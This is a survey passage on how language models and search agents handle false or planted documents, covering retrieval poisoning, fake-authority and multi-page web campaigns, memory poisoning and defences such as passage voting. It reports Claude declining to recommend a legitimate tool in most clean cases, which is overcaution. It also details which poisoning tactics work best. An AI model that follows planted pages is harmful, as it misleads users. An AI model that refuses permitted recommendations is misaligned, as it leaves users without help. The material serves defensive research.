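At r = 70%, the ratio is 2.1/0.3 = 7, so a belief of 40% should become about 82%, as in the example above. At r = 25%, the source is no better than a guess, so the ratio is 1 and the belief should not change. Below 25%, the model should lower its belief in the named answer, and if the source is never right, the model should rule that answer out.

Guo and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma 200 questions each and told them how accurate a predictor was and which answer it had chosen. The table compares the average shift in log-odds with the ideal shift.

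| Declared accuracy | Ideal shift | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |
| 100% | +∞ | 2.10 | 4.41 |

Both models moved towards the answer of a predictor described as always wrong. Qwen chose that answer 49% of the time without a hint and 79% with the predictor's hint. Raising the predictor's declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the shift towards its answer, but added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Gemma therefore gave far too much weight to bad sources and too little to very good ones.

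The models could move away from an answer when given a direct hint against it. If the professor thought the answer was *not* the target, the average shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed when they had to infer that a source with 5% accuracy is evidence against its claims.

Describing the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model reduced the average shift to 0.44 in both models, so the odds of the attacker's answer still rose by about half. In some of the reasoning the researchers examined, the model rejected the suggestion because of its source, and in some it treated the suggestion as an instruction.

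The test closest to a planted web page put the hint inside a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer site, which produced shifts of 2.0 to 3.7. For Gemma, the dog's opinion caused a larger shift in the excerpt than in the user's own words (3.18 against 1.91). Similarly, TRACER's hostile texts worked better in documents than in messages. A warning that the excerpt was untrusted, with an instruction not to rely on its answer, reduced the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0, but the odds were still about 3 to 8 times higher than without the excerpt.

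Reward training could produce this pattern. If a developer gives a model a reward R for choosing the hinted answer, and penalises departures from its earlier behaviour with strength β, the best policy adds R/β to that answer's log-odds whatever the question. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model this way on an artificial task with one informative source and one uninformative source. Because the reward was the same for both, the model learned to follow the uninformative source too, though less than the informative one. The researchers lacked the real models' training records, so they offer this only as a possible cause.

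### Does a larger model know better?

Guo and colleagues needed hundreds of samples per question, which limited them to models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. In other tests, some larger models resisted false claims better when they could already answer the question correctly, but size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models. In their account, the log-odds after a claim are

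w × (log-odds before the claim) + (the push from the claim).

An ideal reasoner has w = 1, and the constant shift in the dog study also implies w = 1. But on arithmetic problems, all nine models tested had a w between 0.20 and 0.65, so they discounted their own beliefs as well as being swayed by the claim. With w = 0.4, a belief held at 9 to 1 counts for only about 2.4 to 1 before the claim is taken into account. The number of parameters did not determine w. The two studies may disagree because Kawada and Kellis read probabilities at the point where the model writes its answer, while Guo and colleagues counted final answers after free reasoning.

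Models can judge a claim correctly and still fail to act on that judgment. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge a proposed answer on its own, then gave them the same answer while they solved the problem. On logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected. Longer reasoning lowered this rate in one model. The same evidence could help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model would have answered more questions correctly without it.

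*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested larger commercial and open models on 3,629 questions about news events, each paired with a fluent passage that supported a false answer. The table shows how often models gave the false answer. In the first and last columns, models were allowed to use both their own knowledge and the passage. In the middle column, they were instructed to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline.

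| Model | Events before training ended | Same events, told to check | Events after training ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% |

Differences in knowledge explain part of the first column, since GPT-5.1 could answer more of the older questions unaided than any other model. But GPT-4.1-Mini adopted false answers more than twice as often as o4-mini, even though the two could answer almost the same number of these questions unaided (1,091 and 1,139). Reasoning probably helps, since o4-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1-Mini is not, but the two also differ in other ways.

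The instruction to check the passage removed most of that advantage, apparently because it also required the model to answer from the passage. In a separate comparison on newer events, Lai and Huang found that telling the model to prioritize the passage, without asking it to check the passage, raised adoption, and that adding the check lowered it. Developers often tell an assistant to answer only from its documents so that it doesn't invent things, but this may also make it give up correct knowledge.

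A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first, recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced, and it barely changed accuracy when the passages were true. A warning thus worked much better here than in the small models, but only because these models had a correct answer to return to. On newer events, the checking prompt made Claude 3.7 Sonnet drop 247 false answers, 243 of which became refusals to answer.

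The newest models in these tests still often follow false documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on facts that every model reliably knew. The models followed the conflicting document in most cases, except on the FaithEval benchmark, whose false claims are easy to recognise. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their own knowledge most often. The study's own documents, which argued for plausible wrong answers in psychology, economics and health, misled models more than the older benchmarks did.

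Only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to be right. Gemini and the two open models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. An answer that mentions the conflict is useful to a customer even if the model picks the wrong side, because a customer who learns that one page lists ninety days and others list two years has a reason to check with the shop.

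When a model has no relevant knowledge, it can still compare sources, but *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) found that several strong models did this badly. The models could freely search four invented worlds with 15,476 articles. With one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, a reasoning model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. GPT-5 hardly searched more when the false article was present, making 6.6 tool calls per question compared with 6.5 without it, even though other articles contained the true answer.

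## How far can a few false documents change an answer?

*The Synthetic Web* placed the false article directly at the top of the search results. A real attacker would first have to get a page in front of the model before it could affect the answer.

### Getting found and being believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a poisoned passage. The *retrieval condition* is that the search step returns the passage among its k results for the question. The *generation condition* is that the passage moves the model to the attacker's answer. The chance of success with one passage is therefore

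Pr(success) = Pr(retrieved) × Pr(model gives the attacker's answer | retrieved).

Suppose an attacker wants the drill shop's assistant to say that the warranty lasts ninety days. A page that closely resembles the customer's question but never states the warranty's length would rank well in the search without changing the answer. A long complaint about a late delivery that mentions a ninety-day warranty in passing might change the model's answer, but the search step would probably leave it out of the ten results.

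Zou and colleagues tested both conditions on three standard collections: Natural Questions, with 2.7 million passages; HotpotQA, with 5.2 million passages and questions that need facts from several of them; and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added five short texts that supported a wrong answer. They assumed an attacker who could neither read the collection nor query the model. The attack succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions with PaLM 2, a Google model, and for 97%, 93% and 92% with GPT-4. No model had a rate below 88%. The researchers presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, but the eight models they tested date from 2023 or earlier.

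The study also tested texts that met only one of the two conditions. On Natural Questions, the search step always found texts that only matched the question, but these changed just 3% of the answers. Texts that made the false claim but weren't written to rank highly changed 69%, although the search step found only about half of them.

These results are less surprising than the size of the collections suggests, because the model read only five passages per question and the attacker had planted five. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages the model read were planted, so it rarely saw the true answer. A model that has to answer from five passages that agree will probably give the answer they support. When the search step returned more than five passages, some were genuine, and the attack's success rate fell.

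The attack's success rate may not fall far when false passages make up a smaller share of the context. Munir and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo with fifty passages per question, at most a tenth of which supported the false answer. Without a defence, the attack still succeeded for 64% to 87% of questions, depending on the collection. The genuine passages may not have helped much, though. On Natural Questions, the top five results in a clean collection included only 18% of the relevant passages.

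False claims also worked better than instructions. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, planted instructions to give the wrong answer succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 97% for false claims. Part of the gap arose because the search step found fewer of the instructions. But these models had little of the training that now teaches models to ignore planted instructions, so the gap has probably grown since.

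### One page against several true ones

The drill shop's attacker controls one page out of ten. The method in PoisonedRAG does much worse with only one planted text per question. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it under that limit and found that it misled GPT-4o on 25% to 54% of questions.

Chang and colleagues give two reasons why a single false page often fails to change a model's answer. Models tend to give answers that several documents share, and answers that agree with what they learned in training. To measure this, the researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents. They replaced the right answer in genuine documents with a wrong one, and mixed these altered documents with correct ones. They then added signs of authority to the altered documents, such as an institution's endorsement and a recent date. The table shows how often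 GPT-4o gave the false answer.

| Share of correct documents | Plain false documents | With signs of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

Plain falsehoods almost never misled GPT-4o when it knew the correct answer and most of the documents were correct. But when the falsehoods carried signs of authority, they misled it nearly half the time, and raising the share of correct documents from 67% to 75% didn't help.

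This seems to contradict Wan, Wallace and Klein, who found that adding scientific references did not make a paragraph more convincing. Two differences between the tests may explain this. Chang and colleagues wrote the authoritative text to fit the question closely, and relevance was the only thing that made text more convincing to the models Wan and colleagues tested. A recent date, unlike a reference, also suggests that the model's own knowledge may be out of date.

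The full attack planted one document per question in the complete collections, with five passages retrieved for each question. Across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, it succeeded on average for 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions. Rewording the question made little difference. Three rounds of related discussion before the question reduced the success rate against GPT-3.5 from 74–90% to 54–61%, perhaps because the discussion contained support for the right answer.

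A more recent attack avoids contradicting the model. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes documents in which the old answer was right but something has since changed. In the drill shop's case, an attacker might write that the manufacturer cut its two-year warranty to ninety days last spring. A model can accept this without rejecting anything it learned in training, and retrieval is largely meant to supply such updates.

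One ToxicRAG document per question succeeded 61% to 91% of the time against four small models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the same test, PoisonedRAG succeeded 22% to 46% of the time. Its documents usually ranked higher, but that did not make up for their less convincing text. On Natural Questions, a planted document came first for 90% of questions with PoisonedRAG and 47% with ToxicRAG.

The retrieval part of this result is weak evidence about the open web. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues kept at most 127 of the 2.7 million genuine passages, so the planted documents had little competition. The same language model also wrote the planted documents and judged whether they worked.

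A single document can mislead reasoning models too. *AdversarialCoT* (2026) reports that one document targeting their reasoning process could raise attack success by up to 23% over earlier methods.

### Products that do not exist

All these questions have settled answers, which a model may have learned in training, but it can't have learned about a product somebody has just made up.

In February 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain tested public chatbots by putting a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, but Claude did not. Nobody else had written about the subject, so Claude could not have found a page that contradicted his. Either it distrusted the page or its search step missed it. Because there were no competing pages, we can learn little from the test about questions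 that many people have written about.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger example from a Chinese television programme in March 2026. The programme's makers invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations, even though they had plenty of real trackers to choose from. This was one demonstration with one product, so it can't give a success rate.

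Bi and colleagues tested the idea by mixing five pages about each of 154 invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real web pages. Ten agents could search the collection and choose which pages to open. The false claim stayed the same across three levels, but its presentation improved. At the first level, it was a bare assertion in something like a forum post. At the second, it appeared inside a buying guide or review. At the third, it came with ratings, certificates and test reports.

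The table shows how often five of the agents recommended an invented brand after seeing a planted page about it. The second figure in each cell is the rate when the prompt warned the agent about unreliable pages.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim in a guide or review | Claim with apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% / 17.2% | 38.6% / 19.6% | 51.6% / 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% / 33.3% | 47.6% / 49.2% | 46.8% / 42.9% |
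| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% / 10.9% | 32.3% / 24.2% | 35.9% / 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% / 25.0% | 45.2% / 24.6% | 31.7% / 23.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% / 54.7% | 63.8% / 51.7% | 65.1% / 46.8% |

Most models did worse when given fake evidence, but Kimi-K3 did not. The warning helped Claude and Kimi-K3 a lot but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made all ten agents' answers slightly less useful. These rates count even weak recommendations such as "worth considering", which a shopper might reasonably ignore.

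The agents rarely looked for independent evidence about a brand, doing so in about 2% of runs with the normal prompt and 17% with the warning. The counts suggest that this is a larger problem than agents failing to correct themselves after they check, although Bi and colleagues conclude that checking seldom leads to correction. With the warning, an agent visibly accepted an invented brand and then found independent evidence in only 23 runs, and it dropped the brand in 17 of them. Reasoning also helped, as switching it off in Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B raised the rate of bad recommendations by 9 to 20 percentage points.

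### Three ways to resist

A model can resist a false page because the page contradicts what it learned in training, because other sources it finds contradict the page, or because it treats the page as unreliable. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found signs of all three in a test of 13 models. They asked for recommendations on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the ten search results with planted ones. The planted pages were always in the results, so the test measured only whether the model accepted their claims.

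The table gives the success rates of five kinds of attack on some of the models. Each cell covers 44 questions, so a single success adds 2.3 percentage points.

| Model | Hidden instruction | Hidden false statement | One fake authority | Three sources that agree | Fake authority and pages citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
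| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 2.3% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The first two columns isolate the difference between an instruction and a false statement, because the hidden text was in the same places on the same pages. Gemini 3 Flash almost never followed the instruction, but it accepted the false statement eight times as often. Sources that seemed to agree with each other were much more effective than either.

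Several planted sources worked better than one when they looked different from each other. Against Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating a single source three times or moving the planted results up or down the list had almost no effect. An attacker would therefore do better to write three pages that seem unrelated than to push one page to the top.

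The most robust models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages might be part of a coordinated campaign and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average and probably relied on what it already knew. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times, which gave it more chances to find contrary sources, but 9.1% of attacks on it still succeeded. Chen and colleagues inferred these habits mostly from counting searches and reading the replies, so the distinctions between the models are approximate.

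Another of their tests shows how two of these habits can lead to bad answers. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source personal assistant, in ten situations such as booking travel or handling payroll. Three planted sources all recommended the same nonexistent add-on. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it all ten times and supplied the command to install it. The model's prior knowledge had helped it resist unfamiliar brands of ordinary products, but it may have had too little knowledge of this newer kind of software. Claude never recommended the invented add-on. But even after the researchers removed the planted pages, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of the ten cases and never gave a useful answer.

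Claude's perfect score of zero in the main test is also hard to reconcile with the 30% to 52% that Bi and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.8. The two tests used different Claude models, and Bi and colleagues counted weak recommendations and planted more pages per brand. A user therefore can't assume that a model that scores zero in one test will resist an attack designed differently.

Newer agents seem somewhat harder to mislead. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) compared older and newer agents when half of the content they received was contaminated. The average rate at which the content misled them was 58.4% for the older group and 42.5% for the five newer agents. Among the newer agents, the rate was 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 39.1% for GPT-5.2.

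### Changing an opinion

An attacker may want to change an answer's tone more than its facts. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists opinion manipulation among the newer aims of attacks on retrieval. Opinion manipulation is harder to measure than a false fact because there is no single wrong answer to look for.

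The study of 13 search agents gives a partial measure of this effect. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's aim. The researchers subtracted the score for the same question without planted pages. They then looked only at failed attacks, in which the model did not recommend the attacker's product. When the planted pages included a fake authority and others citing it, 15.0% of these replies had still moved by at least 0.3. With hidden instructions, the figure was 2.5%.

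For example, the drill shop's assistant might recommend the right drill but describe a rival's as a strong alternative with a better warranty. This would count as a failed attack in an attack success rate. The test covered only single replies about products and services, so it doesn't show whether planted pages can shift a model's account of a political question or change what readers think.

The main dispute about political content concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard attributed this to a deliberate effort to fill the web with material for AI systems to absorb.

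Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disagreed in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August. In their own test of four chatbots, about 5% of replies repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. This happened mostly on questions that reliable sources had barely covered, so they blamed gaps in the available information more than manipulation of the models.

The choice of questions explains at least some of the disagreement. NewsGuard started from claims it knew the network was promoting, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated a person trying to spread the claim. Its audit is therefore better evidence of the worst cases than of how often an ordinary user would meet the problem. But gaps in coverage can also make deliberate manipulation easier. If nobody else has answered a question, an attacker doesn't need to outrank other sources, and the model can't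 find one that contradicts the claim. If the claim is also new, the model's knowledge from training may not help either, and the main protection left is distrust of the site.

### False entries in memory

An entry in an assistant's memory doesn't have to be ranked to be retrieved. The system puts it back into later conversations, so an attacker has to insert the text only once.

The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons took advantage of this. An entry that calls a company a trusted source can change how much weight the model gives to the company's pages months later, when the user has forgotten the button. The entry need not state anything false about a product to have this effect.

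None of the three ways to resist fits this case well. A model can't know from training whom a particular user trusts, and a web search won't find a source that contradicts the user's preference. The model would have to distrust text that looks like the user's own words. It is unclear how much harm the practice does, because Microsoft counted the attempts but not the recommendations they changed.

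### Medical statements

In medicine, a false statement can reach a model through a patient's record or an old guideline. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York put false medical claims into several kinds of text and asked a range of models about them. The models accepted almost half of the claims in hospital discharge notes, but only about a tenth of those in Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT models were among the most resistant. The models seem to have judged claims partly by the type of document, which is sensible for genuine documents but dangerous if someone has altered them. The study tested whether models would accept claims in a prompt, so it doesn't show how often doctors would miss the errors or patients would be harmed.

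False documents may mislead a model even when it knows the right answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with outdated documents in four fields. Without documents, the model answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. Outdated documents misled it in 74 of 83 medical cases, compared with 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 15 in public policy and 2 of 18 in programming. The policy and programming samples are too small for a precise rate, but the rates in both fields are clearly lower than in medicine.

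Medical advice changes often, so a model may not treat a document as suspicious for contradicting what it learned in training. That would explain why GPT-5.5 followed such documents so easily on medical questions, though the counts alone can't confirm it. An old guideline may also come from a reputable body and have been correct when it was published, so checking only for signs of deceit would give a model no reason to reject it.

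## Can a model learn to discount false documents?

In the test of outdated medical documents, GPT-5.5 could answer nearly all the questions correctly without the documents, but it got most of those questions wrong when it was given them. To resist a false document, a model must recognize when the document deserves less weight than other evidence, including what the model learned in training. Researchers have tried to improve this in four ways. They train models on false passages, have them write their own answers first, score documents for credibility, or get a separate answer from each passage and combine the results.

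### Training on true and false passages

A developer can start with a question q whose correct answer y* is known, and collect a set of passages D. Some support the answer, some are irrelevant, and some support a wrong answer. Fine-tuning then lowers the loss

L = −log p(y* | q, D),

so the model learns to give the right answer despite the false passages. Unlike training against planted instructions, this needs an answer key, so it only works for questions with settled answers.

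The model can lower this loss by comparing the passages, learning what the false ones look like, or ignoring all the passages and answering from memory. Ignoring the passages works well if the training questions are about facts the model already knows, but it makes retrieval pointless.

In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three models of about 7 billion parameters with related kinds of training. Self-RAG had learned to assess retrieved passages and its own replies, CAG to use credibility labels, and Knowledgeable-R1 to fall back on its own knowledge when the context was misleading. When the researchers added one false document per question on HotpotQA, Self-RAG gave the exact correct answer 18.3% of the time, CAG 5.8% and Knowledgeable-R1 26.8%. Three ordinary models of similar size, with no defence, scored between 18.5% and 20.1%. CAG's score is misleadingly low because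 the model tends to add explanations, which exact matching counts as errors. The results aren't encouraging, though they don't isolate the effect of the training because the models also had different starting points.

Some training meant to make models more reliable pushes them to follow a document even when it is false. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded two small models for staying faithful to a supplied text. A reply earned the main reward only if a judge model found support in the text for every claim. On a benchmark of faithfulness to documents, the share of replies without an unsupported claim rose from 35% to 82% for MiMo-7B and from 47% to 82% for Qwen3-4B. The reward usefully discourages a model from making things up, but it doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If a page gives the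 drill's warranty as ninety days, a model can earn the full reward by repeating that figure, even if it is wrong.

### Writing down an answer first

A developer can also have a model consult its own knowledge without extra training. In *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a short passage on what it remembers about the question before it sees any documents, so a false page can't influence the passage. If the model has nothing reliable to offer, it can write nothing.

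The model then receives its own passage along with the retrieved ones, each labelled as internal or external. It groups passages that agree, notes conflicts between the groups and drops irrelevant material. It proposes one answer for each group and picks the most reliable. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model bases this choice on the kind of source, confirmation by other sources, frequency, thoroughness and its own confidence. An attacker who plants several detailed pages that agree can fake at least three of these.

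Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Mistral models. When every passage was unhelpful, Astute RAG was the only retrieval method they tested that did at least as well as answering without documents. However, those passages came from a benchmark of noisy search results, and nobody had written them to defeat the method.

The comparison is also limited by what the model remembers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of both Astute RAG and TrustRAG, a later defence that uses the model's knowledge to filter documents. For an obscure drill, the model would have nothing to write in the first step and could only compare the ten pages with one another.

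### Giving each document a score

ReliableRAG, Jiang and colleagues' own method, scores individual facts. A language model breaks each document into *triples* of subject, relation and object, such as (drill, warranty, two years). An evaluator model then gives each triple a credibility score, η, after considering whether the subject and object exist and whether the stated relation between them is true. The system ranks the triples by

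R = αΦ + (1 − α)η,

where Φ is the triple's similarity to the question and α, set to 0.4, controls how much similarity counts. It links the best triples into chains of reasoning, and the answering model reads the chains instead of the documents.

The researchers tested this with two kinds of score. The *ideal* scores were based on origin, with 10 for every Wikipedia document and 1 for every planted one. The evaluator model assigned the others by judging each document's content. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the exact correct answer on three collections of questions. In the last four rows, each question came with one false document.

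| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| No defence, one false document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Ideal scores shown in the prompt | 48.4% | 30.7% | 20.1% |
| Model's scores shown in the prompt | 38.5% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| ReliableRAG, model's scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |

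Simply showing Llama the ideal scores removed almost all the harm from the false document on HotpotQA. A small model can therefore discount a document when it is given reliable scores. Identifying which document to discount is harder. When the evaluator's scores replaced the ideal ones, ReliableRAG lost between 10 and 16 percentage points across the three answering models tested. A second version, which passes on the full source documents behind the chosen triples, lost 13 to 23 points. With the evaluator's scores, ReliableRAG beat the simple prompt by less than two points on HotpotQA, though by more on the other two collections.

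The evaluator, GLM-4-Flash, judged whole documents reasonably well. Given a random genuine document and a random planted one, it scored the genuine one higher about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. For single triples this fell to 67%, partly because a false document also contains true statements. GLM-4-Flash had also written the false documents, so it might do better or worse on another author's. In a simplified version of the system, replacing GLM-4-Flash with the stronger Qwen3.5-35B as the evaluator raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%.

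The evaluator is instructed to judge triples from its internal knowledge and reasoning, so its scores are partly another comparison with memory. They may be least reliable where the answering model most needs help.

### When a label changes the verdict

An application can instead get its scores from outside, for example from a service that rates news sites. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested how models use such labels by giving them a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labelled as having high, medium, low or unknown trust. The model had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, state its confidence, and decide whether to search further. The researchers then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the text of the evidence, and asked again.

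They counted a pair of answers if the model was at least 70% confident in either one. Across three datasets and two prompts, the swap changed 4% to 23% of verdicts from 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. It changed 16% to 50% of verdicts from Veri-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to check facts. Veri-R1 ran with an unfamiliar prompt format, so its figures may not reflect normal use.

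Whether these changes are errors depends on what labels are for. Su and colleagues think a label should affect a model's confidence and its decision to search, while the content of the evidence should determine the verdict. But under Bayes' rule, evidence from a worse source should count for less, so it is reasonable for a model to switch from "supported" to "insufficient" when all its sources lose their good rating. Most of the changes were to or from "insufficient". The reversals between "supported" and "refuted", which made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test, are harder to defend. In one case, raising the label of a Facebook post from low to high turned "supported" into "refuted", and the model was 95% confident both times.

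Reinforcement learning made the larger Qwen3 model more sensitive to labels, raising the share of changed verdicts in the main test from 10.5% to 15.0%, although the labels were not part of the reward. The training data may have contributed, because the correct verdict was "refuted" for every training claim with a low-trust source. Stating the rule in the prompt didn't help either. For the trained 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the share from 8.9% to 20.0%, mostly because the model answered "insufficient" more often. The prompt also included advice not to commit to an answer when the only evidence was low-trust.

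The researchers' remedy, *trust-swap augmentation*, shows the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The correct verdict is the same both times, so following the labels doesn't help the model find it. For the smaller model, this reduced the share of changed verdicts by a relative 7% to 35% in four of six settings. In the main test, the share fell from 8.9% to 7.8%, while accuracy held steady and confidence still responded to the labels. The improvement also carried over to a test with all the labels removed.

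But the remedy did not reduce reversals, and it had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. That model's training was short (311 claims and 25 steps), so longer training might work better. An attacker who gets a page onto a highly rated site can still benefit from the site's label.

### Letting the passages vote

A false passage can influence how a model reads all the other passages in its context. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. A planted passage can then affect only the answer drawn from it, regardless of its content, which makes a mathematical guarantee of robustness possible.

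Suppose the drill shop's search step returns ten passages. Seven support "two years", one supports "five years", and two say nothing about the warranty. If each passage has one vote, "two years" wins by seven to one. An attacker who can rewrite m passages does best to rewrite ones that say "two years" so that they say "five years". The right answer then has 7 − m votes and the wrong one 1 + m, so it still wins as long as

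7 − m > 1 + m,

or m < 3. The answer is safe if the attacker rewrites one or two passages. With three, the vote is tied at four each.

An attacker's answer of "ninety days" starts with no votes, so the right answer still wins as long as 7 − m > m, where m is the number of rewritten passages. This holds for up to three rewritten passages. An error that already appears on a genuine page is easier to promote because it starts with at least one vote.

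The usual attacker adds new pages and can't edit existing ones. Each page added pushes the lowest-ranked passage out of the ten. If the two passages that give no answer were at the bottom, the first two planted pages would remove no votes for "two years". After three planted pages for "five years", "two years" would still win by six votes to four. This holds however clever the planted text is, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question.

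Real answers are harder to count because "two years" and "24 months" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and asks the model to answer from those keywords alone. With the settings used for short answers, a keyword needs two votes when eight passages give an answer. One planted page in favour of "five years" would therefore be enough to put it on the list with "two years", and the model would have to choose between them. The researchers certify a question by checking that the model answers correctly from every keyword list an attacker could produce.

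The table shows results for Mistral-7B with ten passages. In the last two columns, one of the ten is malicious. The certified figure is the share of questions the model will answer correctly whatever the malicious passage says.

| Questions about recent news | Correct, no attack | Certified correct | Correct under a test attack with false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 69% | none | 16% |
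| RobustRAG with keywords | 71% | 38% | 72% |

Each figure comes from 100 questions. The gap between 38% and 72% arises because the guarantee covers the worst possible passage, while the test used one particular attack. The method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG on short questions, depending on the version and the type of question.

The guarantee fails if the attacker controls more passages than the margin allows, and no question could be certified with five of ten passages corrupted. It also fails if few genuine passages contain the answer. If only two of the ten pages mentioned the warranty, two planted pages would be enough for a tie. And because the guarantee applies only after retrieval, it doesn't limit how many planted pages reach the top ten. PoisonedRAG filled nearly all of a model's five retrieved passages with false ones, so its false answer would easily win the vote.

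The later *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a different method from ReliableRAG, is meant to preserve more information than keywords do. It also starts with one answer per document. A second model then checks which answers contradict each other, and the system finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions among their answers. Between equally large sets, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, on the theory that attackers find it harder to reach the top of the search results. The answering model then reads the chosen documents in full.

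If the checker were perfect, this would remove every malicious document as long as they made up less than half of the total. With an imperfect checker, the main theorem requires that at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted and that the checker's error rates are low enough. Under those conditions, success is highly probable when there are many documents, but it isn't guaranteed for a particular set of ten. The checker was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one.

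PRA-RAG looks for a majority among combinations of passages. It represents each combination of n passages as a vector and finds the smallest region containing more than half of the vectors. Of K passages with ε poisoned, the clean combinations form a majority if

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n),

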